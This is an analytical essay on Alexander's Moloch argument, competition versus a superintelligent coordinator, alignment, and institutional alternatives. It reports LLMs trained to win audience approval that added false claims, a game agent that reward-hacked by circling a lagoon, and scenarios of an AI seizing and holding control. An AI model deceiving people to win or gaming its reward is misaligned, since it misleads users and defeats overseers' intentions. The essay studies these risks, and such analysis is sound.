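Ngo's parody, *Meditations on Mot*, argues that blaming problems on a lack of coordination explains too much, just as blaming them on a lack of technology would. Its character Carl says Alexander treats coordination as a single scale, with Moloch at one end and one person in charge at the other. Carl thinks people have to invent ways of coordinating, just as they invent machines, and he ranks the limited liability company with the steam engine for its contribution to prosperity. He thinks people must also protect these inventions from hijackers, since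 fascists and communists both gained power by appealing to the benefits of cooperation. In Las Vegas, where Alexander saw Moloch, Carl sees thousands of employees who turn up every day and work harder than they need to.

One reader replied that coordination still deserves special attention because how people coordinate determines which technologies they build. That may be true, but it doesn't show that Alexander's fourteen problems have one cause or one solution.

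### Slack

Alexander himself later described how competition can produce its own restraints in *Studies On Slack* (2020). Slack, a term he takes from Mowshowitz, is room to act without being eliminated for falling short of maximum competitiveness. He imagines a planet of blind animals that could evolve an eye in three parts. Each part makes an animal need 1 per cent more food, and no part is any use without the other two. An animal with a complete eye would beat all its rivals. But if the fittest always survive and the least fit always die, an animal with only the first part dies before its descendants can develop the second. Eyes can evolve only where competition is weaker, for example after a disaster has left plenty of empty land. With no competition at all, a few animals might develop eyes by chance, but eyes wouldn't spread.

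A population with some slack can therefore end up stronger than one without it. But no individual can create the slack, because an animal that competes less hard than its neighbours loses. Alexander describes an experiment in which scientists divided insects into groups and killed off any group that grew too large, hoping that the insects would evolve to have fewer young. Instead, the insects became cannibals, since those that ate their neighbours' young could go on having many of their own.

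Restraint can evolve when selection acts on groups as well as on their members. The members need shared rules and a way to punish anyone who breaks them, and the group has to compete with others whose rules are different. A cell that multiplies without limit does well for a while, but it eventually kills the body it lives in. Bodies compete with other bodies, so evolution has given them immune systems that destroy cancerous cells. Companies that promote people for good work should likewise displace companies whose executives do nothing but flatter their superiors. A university may gain by giving its researchers tenure, since researchers who face a review every year will write fashionable papers rather than start much longer projects.

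Too much protection from competition also causes problems. Xerox, which had a monopoly on photocopiers, invented much of the modern personal computer but wasn't the first company to bring one to market. Sears went to the other extreme and made its departments trade with one another like separate firms, which helped to ruin it.

Two-level selection is a good answer to the idea that the most ruthless competitor always wins. But the groups still compete with each other, so they keep only as much slack as helps them win. Tenure, for example, would survive if it produced better research, whether or not it made professors happy. The process also needs many groups, so that one can fail without destroying the rest. Alexander presents the process only as a possibility.

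### How fast an advantage spreads

A simple model shows what these restraints would have to counteract. Suppose a ruthless type makes up 0.1 per cent of a population and grows 2 per cent faster per generation than everyone else. The ratio of ruthless people to others starts at 1 to 999 and rises by 2 per cent each generation, so after *t* generations it is 1.02^*t*/999. The type reaches half the population when 1.02^*t* = 999, so *t* = ln 999/ln 1.02, or about 349 generations. After another 349, it makes up 99.9 per cent.

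| Advantage per generation | Generations to reach half | With 25-year generations | With one-day generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 349 | 8,700 years | 349 days |
| 1% | 694 | 17,400 years | 1.9 years |
| 0.1% | 6,910 | 173,000 years | 19 years |
| 0 or less | never | never | never |

A smaller advantage delays the takeover but doesn't prevent it. Punishment can prevent it by cancelling the advantage or turning it into a disadvantage. Suppose others catch one in ten of the ruthless type in each generation, and getting caught reduces a person's offspring by 30 per cent. The average penalty is then 3 per cent, which turns a 2 per cent advantage into a disadvantage of about 1 per cent. The type's share then halves roughly every 69 generations.

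The advantage may also shrink as the type spreads, because fewer trusting people are left to exploit or because others learn to counter it. If the advantage fell steadily to zero as the type's share reached 20 per cent, and became negative above that, the type would level off there.

Shocks can also reverse the advantage. A 2 per cent edge multiplies the ratio of the ruthless type to everybody else by 7.2 over 100 generations. If a disaster then kills more than 86 per cent of the ruthless type and spares everybody else, the ruthless type ends up with a smaller share than it started with. But such disasters have to come often enough. In another example from *Studies On Slack*, animals that carry a shield against solar flares need 1 per cent more food. If flares come once in an eon, unshielded animals replace the shielded ones long before the next flare, which kills nearly all the unshielded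 animals.

Alexander's side can accept this model and reply that the restraints may fail once machines can copy themselves. At human speed, a 2 per cent edge takes thousands of years to win half the population, which gives people time to notice the problem and punish whoever is causing it. A program with the same edge that copied itself every day would win half the population in less than a year. Punishment also works only while the punishers are stronger, and a disaster that ruins a human society might do little harm to software with backups elsewhere.

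A commenter on *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested how a good past could lead to a bad future. At first, new technology makes people more competitive and also helps them achieve what they value. When technology nears its limit, any further gain in one reduces the other, and the future could move toward either more competitiveness or more of what people value. If this is right, Hanson's four billion years all fall in the period before that limit, when both could increase together.

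### Language models that compete for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) looked for a trade-off between success and honesty in AI systems. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote competing messages about the same product, candidate or story, and twenty simulated people with different personalities, all played by another model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained each writing model to write more like the message the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of each message.

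They then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for each task. A trained model that was no better than the original would win half the time, so the gains below are percentage points above 50. A different model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false claims. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Messages with false claims, before | After |
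|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased, so nine of the ten measures got worse, even though the models were told to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. Real people also read pairs of sales pitches, one by the original version of Llama and one by the trained version, and preferred the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent.

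The paper's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from the simpler training method and the second from text feedback. Its election figures also combine results from different models. The percentages can also mislead because the starting rates were low. The 14.0 per cent rise, for example, was from 2.28 to 2.60 misleading pitches per hundred.

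The experiment supports Alexander on one point, that selecting for success can make competitors less honest even when nobody intends it. But the simulated customers couldn't return a product or remember who had lied to them, so the experiment left out most of the restraints that his critics rely on. It also didn't show that a model had to deceive people to win. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly any more successful. And a single round of training can't show whether deception would have kept rising.

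### Which values have to survive

Even if competition leaves plenty of value in the world, it may not preserve the values people hold today, as Hanson accepts. He points out that creatures have usually gotten what they want because evolution has changed their wants as their surroundings changed. He expects such changes to continue until people's descendants value reproduction directly, after which their values won't need to change again.

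Hanson is content with modest value drift, and he asks which values Alexander wants to keep fixed. Alexander presumably doesn't mind if future people like different songs, but he wouldn't be satisfied if they cared only about reproducing. He must want to fix values at some level in between, and Hanson doesn't see why everyone else should choose the same level or care about it as much. Suppose people got so used to communicating by text that most lost interest in music but still enjoyed other arts. Hanson wouldn't find that terrible, and certainly not bad enough to justify a dangerous gamble.

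This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to protect "human values" without saying which ones. It has less force against Alexander's worst case, in which nobody is conscious, because that would be a disaster at almost any level one might choose. Hanson replies that he sees no good reason to think competition is more likely than an AI ruler to cause that outcome.

In *The past and future of good and evil*, Hanson argues that values can also drift because competition is too weak. He suggests that wealth and peace have let people return to the attitudes of foragers, who believed that a group must coordinate to keep dangerous competition from undermining its shared values. Alexander believes something similar, and the belief could be true even if Hanson is right about where it comes from.

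*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025) goes further and credits competition with creating human values. Plankton compete fiercely in a largely uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced all the others. Whenever one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, as with the ruthless type that levels off at 20 per cent. Millidge thinks human kindness evolved because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, and that anger evolved to punish cheats. He sees less value in slack, which he thinks mostly lets creatures drift at random, usually for the worse.

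Millidge expects competition to produce such values only under certain conditions. The competitors need roughly equal power, so that the weaker ones can band together against the strongest. They also have to gain from dealing with one another, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. They can't be too good at calculating, either. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out every occasion on which theft would benefit them. A machine that could work it out might cooperate just as often, but Millidge doubts it would have values in the philosopher's sense. Machines might also merge instead of trading, or monitor one another so closely that cheating became impossible.

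One reader answered that no natural force, including competition and slack, reliably produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed. He claimed only that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution, and he accepted that a society of cooperating machines might not include humans. Another reader observed that people became kind to others of similar power but have treated weaker species much worse. Humans would be the weaker species if machines became far more powerful than them.

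In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith complains that Alexander's essay doesn't separate two problems. One is a contest like an arms race, where every competitor loses and so all would welcome a way out. The other is that some competitors might win because of what they value. Carlsmith imagines "locusts" that want only to consume resources as fast as possible. They would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and anybody who wanted to use the galaxy for something, even paper clips, would fall behind. A treaty couldn't solve this because the locusts would have no reason to sign it.

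Carlsmith also doubts that history can settle the matter. Liberal societies have done well for about a hundred years, but they have competed against only a few of the possible alternatives. Nobody knows how much harm locusts could do, since that depends partly on whether defenders would have the advantage in a war in space. A commenter on the forum copy of Carlsmith's talk guessed that there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance they would, and that ignoring the locusts would therefore lose about a fifth of the future's value.

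## What the case for a superintelligent coordinator assumes

Even if competition will eventually destroy everything people value, as Alexander argues, his case for building a gardener depends on seven further assumptions. One AI system must get so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Its makers must be able to align it, which means making it pursue the goals they intend, and somebody must combine what billions of people want into those goals. The system must have no internal politics, stay good for as long as it rules, and know enough to rule well. Finally, the attempt to build it must not cause a disaster.

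### An unassailable lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives each language model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than fifty tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen more models had taken the lead by June 2026, but Epoch noted in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that none kept it nearly as long. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days, and the median lead was about seven weeks.

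Epoch counts models rather than companies, which makes the lead look less stable than it was. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1, also from OpenAI, replaced it, so the company stayed ahead for more than six months. But its rivals have stayed close. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro still led in June 2026 with 161.3 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.0, and either score could easily be a few points off. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the top three models on a different index in July came from three companies and scored within three points of one another.

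Others catch up fairly quickly too. Epoch AI estimated that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind the best closed ones. The gap grows to six months if an open model has to beat the older closed model's score rather than come within the margin of error. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best systems. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

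A lead of a few months could still be decisive if progress became as fast as Alexander expects. Capability would have to double about every twelve days for a four-month lead to make one project a thousand times as capable as the next. The statistician I. J. Good concluded in 1965 that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why an acceleration in AI progress might not be self-sustaining, meaning that AI systems keep speeding up progress even when nobody adds researchers or computing power. The paper's basic model has two feedback loops. In one, past improvements to algorithms make the next improvement easier or, more often, harder to find. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find further improvements.

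The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Let *a* be the elasticity of new improvements with respect to past ones, *b* the elasticity of AI capability with respect to better algorithms, and *c* the elasticity of new improvements with respect to AI capability. Progress accelerates by itself only if

*a* + *bc* > 1.

Suppose, for example, that *a* is 0.5 and *bc* is 0.4. Their sum is 0.9, and the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency falls by about 7 per cent each time efficiency doubles. If *bc* rises to 0.6, the sum is 1.1 and the growth rate rises by about 7 per cent with each doubling. A machine can therefore contribute a great deal to designing its successor without setting off an explosion.

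Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the condition holds if each extra point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, is that this gain has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9 per cent gain per point would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times at the threshold. So the process doesn't yet seem to sustain itself. But they also see plenty of evidence that the gain per point has been rising, and crossing the threshold soon is possible in their model. Shortages of data, computing power or human judgement could then slow the process down again.

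Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not produce a single winner. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which developers share improvements, and the whole field can become self-amplifying even though no developer would be on its own. All the developers would then speed up together. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an AI that gets much better at AI research without improving as much at other work. Such a system would be poorly equipped to suppress rival governments.

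A LessWrong reader made the related point that solving many kinds of problem, seizing power and holding power are three different things, which proponents of one dominant AI treat as one. A specialist may beat a generalist at seizing power, and whoever already holds it has allies, resources and a defender's advantage.

Defenders can reply that leads in ordinary times are weak evidence of what would happen once the feedback passes its threshold, and that a public index can't measure what companies keep private. They can also say that the leader needs only enough time to stop everyone else. That may be true, but the argument then depends on what the leader would do with that time.

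### Goals its makers chose

Alexander asserts that the winning machine could share human values. Yudkowsky, whose early proposal describes what such a machine might aim for, now thinks nobody should try to build one. He and the AI researcher Nate Soares write in *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that "Humanity isn't able to get any particular goals into an AI". They expect a superintelligence built in a hurry to kill everyone, whoever builds it, and they call for an international ban.

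Developers have found that even much weaker demands are hard to meet. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for its score, so it circled a lagoon and hit the same targets again and again. A gardener would have to care about the right things even once nobody could correct it.

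Researchers found this fault in a game, where it did no harm, and methods may improve. But developers can test a system only while they can still switch it off. They would have to infer from those tests how it would behave once it was too powerful to switch off, and they would get no second attempt if they were wrong.

Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful about AI in general. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he takes the risk seriously but considers the claim that nearly all capable AIs would seek power in dangerous ways one of the weaker parts of the usual argument. An AI whose goals have a deadline, or which soon has all the resources it can use, gains much less from ruling the universe. But this doesn't help Alexander much. An AI that is safe because it has no interest in ruling the universe would make a poor gardener, since the gardener's job is to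 take control of everything and keep it.

Obedience wouldn't be enough either. The same LessWrong reader who distinguished seizing power from holding it pointed out that obedient agents can carry out a bad plan extremely well. Doctors once promoted lobotomies in good faith, and greater obedience would have led to more of them.

### One goal for everybody

Even if developers could give an AI any goal they liked, they would still need one that represents people who disagree about religion, freedom and what a good life is. Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem since Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about it around 1950.

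Suppose a superintelligent coordinator must decide what to do with a distant planet on behalf of three people. Ann prefers parks to cities and cities to wilderness. Ben prefers cities to wilderness and wilderness to parks. Cal prefers wilderness to parks and parks to cities. Two of the three therefore prefer parks to cities, two prefer cities to wilderness, and two prefer wilderness to parks. Whichever option the coordinator chooses, two people would both prefer the same alternative.

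Arrow showed that no voting rule gets around this problem. His theorem covers methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. If such a method puts one option above another whenever everybody does, and orders any two options based only on how individuals rank those two, then one person's preferences always prevail.

The theorem applies to methods that use only rankings. Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the machine would also consider how strongly people want things. It can therefore avoid the theorem's result, but only by comparing one person's feelings with another's. If Ann, Ben and Cal each give ten points to their first choice, four to their second and none to their third, every option gets fourteen. Ben then gets his cities if the machine judges that he feels things slightly more intensely than the others do,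 so somebody has to decide how it makes that judgement.

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly hope that the disagreements would shrink once the machine extrapolates people's wishes. Where people still disagreed about fundamentals, the machine would look for principles they accepted for settling such disputes. Yudkowsky and Soares would include all living humans because that is the obvious default that different parties could agree on, not because it is ideal. Animals would count to the extent that living people care about them, or would care if they knew more.

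The two authors admit that people could argue endlessly over the details, but say they would love to have this problem, which they regard as moot while nobody can aim an AI at any goal. They also ask the machine to solve only enough of humanity's problems to avoid a catastrophe. That is much easier, because Ann, Ben and Cal can disagree about parks and still agree that they would rather not die. But Alexander wants a ruler who optimises for human values across the universe, and that ruler would keep facing choices like the one about parks.

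### No internal politics

Some of the LessWrong readers who objected that a monarch depends on his supporters cited *The Dictator's Handbook*, a popular book about how rulers keep power. According to the book, dictators and elected leaders both have to satisfy supporters, and they differ mainly in how many. The number determines what a ruler spends money on. A king with $100 million could build roads worth $200 to each of a million people, or give $100,000 to each of the thousand officers who keep him on the throne. The roads would do twice as much good, but each officer would get only $200 of benefit from them instead of $100,000.

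One commenter added that Stalin's purges were a standard way to deal with possible rivals. If so, a ruler who began with decent aims may still do terrible things because he is insecure.

Some of the same readers prefer an AI to a king because it has no generals, but a large system may have parts that do the work of generals. One reader divided the problem into getting a singleton and explaining how it then makes decisions. The parts of an AI might come into conflict, just as royal families fight over the succession and parties split into factions. A defender answered that there are very many possible AI designs, and that people might find one that is stronger than all other agents combined and whose parts never develop goals of their own. If no such design exists, this defender thought, humanity is just as doomed as before.

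Distance makes the requirement harder to meet. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) notes that Mars landers must act on their own because signals from Earth take so long to arrive. The delay is about three to twenty-two minutes each way, and a signal to the nearest star and back takes more than eight years. A gardener for the whole universe would have to leave most decisions to distant copies of itself. Those copies would need discretion, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig doubt that even machines could write contracts covering everything that might happen.

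The defenders' best reply is that identical copies could still cooperate if they kept the same goal. A king can't copy his goals into his officers, but software might be able to check that each copy's goals match the original's. The checks would have to keep working as the copies learned different things and rewrote themselves in response.

### Staying good

Hanson fears what would happen to any world government, human or artificial, after it took power. He argues that large systems decay and some destroy themselves. So far, the only reliable remedy has been competition with other systems, which take over when one fails. A superintelligent coordinator would end that competition. He also expects central rulers to discourage people from settling places too far away to control.

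He offers no figures for how often large systems decay, and a machine might not decay the way an empire does. But a ruler meant to last forever must be extremely reliable. If it has a chance *p* of going bad each year, the chance that it is still good after *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an annual risk of one in a thousand, it has a 37 per cent chance of staying good for a thousand years and a less than one in twenty thousand chance of staying good for ten thousand. For an even chance of staying good for a billion years, the annual risk must be below about one in 1.4 billion.

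This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same, and defenders can reject that assumption. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first century and halves every century after that, the chance that the gardener stays good forever is about 81 per cent. So the dispute is over whether a ruler without rivals would become steadily safer or would always face some minimum risk from surprises and its own mistakes.

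Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that an institution built on advanced AI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years or more, because a digital system can store exact copies of its goals, compare them and repair any errors. But the same techniques would also preserve a mistake or a tyranny. One anarchist critic of Bostrom imagines an apparatus of control that continues with no conscious mind in charge, which would be worse than a dictator who enjoyed his power.

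A superintelligent coordinator that people could not correct would make its designers' early mistakes permanent. Yudkowsky's original proposal allowed humanity's collective will to rewrite or replace the machine. But the power to rewrite it gives factions something to fight over and lets people's values drift in the ways Alexander fears.

The worry about expansion is hard to answer because a gardener that wanted more people to flourish would have a reason to settle other stars. On Bostrom's definition, though, independent colonies within reach would threaten its position, and it might not learn for years that a colony had become independent. It could avoid this risk by not expanding, but then most of the universe would have no gardener.

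### Knowing enough

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planning board could have the information it would need to set prices and production targets for a whole economy. He was answering supporters of central planning, who argued that a board with enough information could do this. A shopkeeper knows which customers are loyal and which lorries are about to make a journey half empty. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words, and some of it is out of date within hours, so Hayek concluded that the people who have it should make the decisions.

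Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this argument. They model a headquarters and two local managers, such as a chain and the people who run two of its cafés. Each puts effort into the business before they divide its earnings, and each puts in more if it expects a larger share. Who should own the cafés depends on two numbers. The first, *λ*, is the factor by which joint control increases the value of a manager's effort. The second, *α*, is the fraction of that effort's value, before any gain from joint control, that a manager could keep by running the café alone.

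If headquarters owns everything, the part of a manager's incentive that depends on ownership is *λ*/6. If managers own their cafés, it is 1/6 + *α*/2. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive when

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

Central ownership also gives headquarters a stronger incentive, so it produces more in total whenever this condition holds. If a manager alone could keep a fifth of the value, joint control has to raise it by more than 60 per cent.

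Hayek's argument applies when each manager knows things about the neighbourhood that nobody else can use. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning an oven, because the oven is no use without the manager who knows what the neighbours like. If headquarters owns it, the manager also has less reason to learn, since she would leave with nothing if she fell out with the chain. Local ownership is therefore always better in this case. But if AI can extract her knowledge from sales records and send it to headquarters, the earlier condition applies again.

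Hayek also thought that no single mind could process so much information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent this by letting headquarters handle only *K* of *N* local businesses. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*)(1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

If there are 100 businesses and *α* is 0.2, a headquarters that can handle 10 of them needs a multiplier above 12. The threshold falls to 2.4 if it can handle 50 and to 1.2 if it can handle all 100. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central control may be worthwhile even with a smaller multiplier.

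Some firms have profitably taken decisions away from local managers. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and give out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to its headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. But neither firm had to govern people who couldn't leave, and both could check their decisions against sales in a competitive market.

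The formula also poses a problem for a gardener, because it depends on the ratio of *N* to *K*. If AI makes the ruler ten times better at processing information and the economy ten times more complicated, the ruler is no better placed than before. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that machines may multiply the situations a planner has to consider. They add that AI does badly in rare cases with little data, and that people's more unusual preferences may always be hard for a machine to learn. They still expect such cases to shrink as a share of the economy, and they conclude that powerful AI will bring much more central control. They warn, however, that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power.

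Alexander's defenders can reply more simply that a gardener needn't plan anything. The King of the Lake only had to know who was running a filter and punish anyone who wasn't, which he could do without knowing how to raise fish. A gardener that made a few rules and left the rest to markets would need far less knowledge than Hayek's planners. It would still have to know which rules to make, and notice when someone invented a new kind of pollution.

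### A safe road there

Yudkowsky has argued that the first people to build a powerful AI they can control must use it for a "pivotal act", one that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems. He says he doesn't advocate this and that it only gives a rough idea of how much power the act would require. Carlsmith asks what else somebody with that much power could do.

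Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objected to such plans in a 2022 LessWrong post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. A company that intends to shut down its rivals by force gives them good reason to distrust it and to hurry. Critch thought it better for many people and institutions to share the job of controlling dangerous AI. Supporters of such plans usually reply that these institutions may not act in time. That could be true, but rivals would probably respond to the plan long before anyone could carry it out, so the harm would come before any benefit.

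A simple model shows how the hope of building a gardener could itself create a multipolar trap. Two companies are racing, and each thinks it gets nothing if the other wins. If both are careful, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins unless rushing causes a catastrophe, which both put at 40 per cent. Rushing therefore raises a company's chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent if its rival is careful, and from zero to 30 per cent if its rival also rushes. So both rush, though both would prefer that neither did.

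The result changes if the companies think a rush would be fatal nine times in ten. Rushing alone then offers a 10 per cent chance instead of 50, so neither has a reason to rush unless it expects the other to. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point without numbers. They warn governments not to treat superintelligence as a prize, because people who believe the winner decides what to do with it will race to build it. They think the belief is false and call superintelligence "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp".

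Yudkowsky, who helped found this tradition, and Soares want governments to agree on a ban, so they now rely on the human coordination that Alexander expected to fail.

Carlsmith's own worry is the wish for control behind the project. He notes that Alexander calls the choice between tyranny and disorder a hard problem but, by the end of the essay, seems to have chosen to risk a Stalin. As Carlsmith reads Yudkowsky, an agent consists of its values and its power to act on them, and any sufficiently capable agent will seek power. People therefore can't condemn a hostile AI for seeking power, only for having the wrong values. On this view, people who want to rule the universe for the sake of good values look uncomfortably like the AI they fear.

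He also describes how superintelligence could weaken a common reason for letting someone else rule, which is that the other person is wiser. If an AI could make anybody as wise as Abraham Lincoln, Lincoln would differ from other candidates only in his values, and most people trust their own values.

Carlsmith allows that seeking power can be acceptable, since people use power to cure diseases and used it to defeat the Nazis. He also distinguishes someone who would accept power if it had no moral downside from someone who is working to become dictator. But he thinks societies learned to suspect people who seek control for good reasons, and that checks and balances, individual rights and pluralism came partly from those lessons. A theory that covers only agents and their goals may not explain why those protections exist.

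### If every alternative is worthless

Alexander's defenders can concede that all of these assumptions are doubtful and still recommend gambling on a superintelligent coordinator, because if competition will eventually destroy everything of value, even a small chance of a good coordinator is better than none.

Let *g* be the chance that a gardener works, and let *v* be the value of the best alternative as a fraction of what a good gardener would achieve. If a failed gardener leaves nothing of value, the gamble is worth taking when *g* > *v*. If each of the seven assumptions has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, then *g* is 0.8^7, or about 21 per cent. The gamble is then worth taking if *v* is a thousandth, but not if it is a half.

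But a failed gardener might leave something worse than nothing, such as a tyranny that lasts as long as the good version would have. If that outcome is as bad as success would be good, the condition becomes *g* − (1 − *g*) > *v*, and *g* must exceed one half even when every alternative is worthless. The argument also compares building a gardener now with never building one. People could instead wait until they knew more about alignment, unless competition would ruin them first.

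Hanson accepts the logic and would consider taking the chance if people were quite sure that every alternative led to almost no value in the long run. Given competition's record so far, he doesn't think their situation is anything like that. Even the forum commenter who took Carlsmith's locusts seriously guessed that ignoring them would lose only a fifth of the future's value. If that were the only danger, *v* would be about 0.8.

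Some readers told Hanson that he had taken the essay too literally and that Alexander meant only that bad equilibria are bad. Hanson replied that this was a well-expressed mood but did nothing to support building an AI god.

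## The case for better institutions, contracts and markets

Hanson rejects an AI god and instead proposes innovation, which he calls the usual answer to bad equilibria. He thinks that for most problems somebody has already come up with a plausible solution, and that people now need to try it on a small scale. Each success makes it easier to persuade others to adopt the solution together. Each success would also weaken the case for gambling on an AI god, because that case depends on the alternatives being nearly worthless.

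Hanson (2019), in *Best Cause*, explains why such trials are rare. Academics are rewarded for proving theorems about a new institution and testing it in a laboratory, and sometimes for a simple field experiment. Businesses will adopt an idea that already works and needs only a few adjustments. Hardly anyone pays for the stage in between, when an organisation tries the idea, finds out what goes wrong and changes it. Money would help, but Hanson thinks the scarcest resource is organisations willing to put up with the disruption. In another post, *Needed*, he writes that his own work on prediction markets is stuck at this stage. He accepts that some institutions can only be tried on a large scale, but says most have smaller versions worth trying first.

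People who take this approach ask what keeps a particular trap going and then choose a tool that acts on that cause, rather than looking for one cure for Moloch.

### Why better arrangements go unused

Yudkowsky sorted these causes in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). His main example is babies who can't digest food and have to be fed through a vein. For decades, the fat in the American formula came from soybean oil, which can damage the liver. In a trial he cites of babies who already had liver damage, 18 of the 49 who received soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of the 42 who received fish oil. Yet for years only one American hospital could provide the fish oil formula, and nobody could legally sell it across state lines.

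Yudkowsky puts part of the blame on decision-makers who gain little from deciding well. Scientists could have settled the matter with a large study, but journals and universities reward discoveries much more than confirmations. He also blames information that people can't pass on convincingly. Someone who knows about the babies sounds like everyone else demanding attention for a cause, just as an honest used-car seller sounds like a dishonest one.

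His remaining category is the bad Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone is making their best choice given what everyone else is doing. In the most frustrating cases, a better arrangement would be just as stable if people could get to it. For example, buyers and sellers each use the classified-advertising site Craigslist because the other group is there, and a better site would start out with neither.

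Suppose a site's value to each user is proportional to the number of people who use it, and the new site is 20 per cent better than Craigslist at any given size. If a share *x* of people have moved, the new site is worth 1.2*x* and Craigslist is worth 1 − *x*. The new site is worth more once *x* exceeds 1/2.2, or about 45 per cent. If fewer people than that have moved, they drift back to Craigslist, but if more have, everyone else follows them.

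A single push could therefore move everybody to a better website permanently, whereas the fish farmers need constant enforcement. When the problem is missing information, somebody has to reward people for revealing what they know, because enforcement doesn't help.

Occasionally, the whole editorial board of an overpriced journal resigns and starts a new one, and researchers in the field send their papers there instead. Yudkowsky thinks this would happen more often if scientists had a customary way of making promises that take effect only once enough people have joined.

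He warns that one failure often has several causes. Paying for a larger study of fish oil would not have been enough, because doctors might not have heard of the results and regulators would still have stood in the way. American regulators eventually approved the fish-oil product for children with this kind of liver damage in 2018.

### Rules made by the users

Fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals are common-pool resources, which means that it is hard to keep people out and that whatever one person takes is unavailable to others. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders who share an open pasture will inevitably ruin it. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, objected that he had assumed the herders couldn't change the rules. Fishermen are free to talk to one another, unlike the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, whom the police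 deliberately keep apart.

Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies for those that recorded who used a resource, what rules they followed and what condition it was in. They ended up with 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of inshore fishermen. Of the 44 fishing groups, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much they could take, and none of them was managed by a government. Among the irrigation systems, 18 of the 25 managed by farmers performed well, or 72 per cent. Ostrom reports that 40 per cent of government systems did, although her count of seven out of twelve is 58 per cent. The farmers did better on either figure, but the numbers are small.

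She hoped to find particular rules that made the difference, and she couldn't. Her team counted 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do with it, and what worked in one place failed in another. She then looked for more general features that long-lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked. After later revisions by other researchers, her design principles are roughly these:

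1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people affected can help change the rules.
4. Someone monitors both the users and the resource, and the monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start very low and rise for people who keep breaking the rules.
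6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. If the resource belongs to a larger system, users organise in layers, with small groups inside bigger ones.

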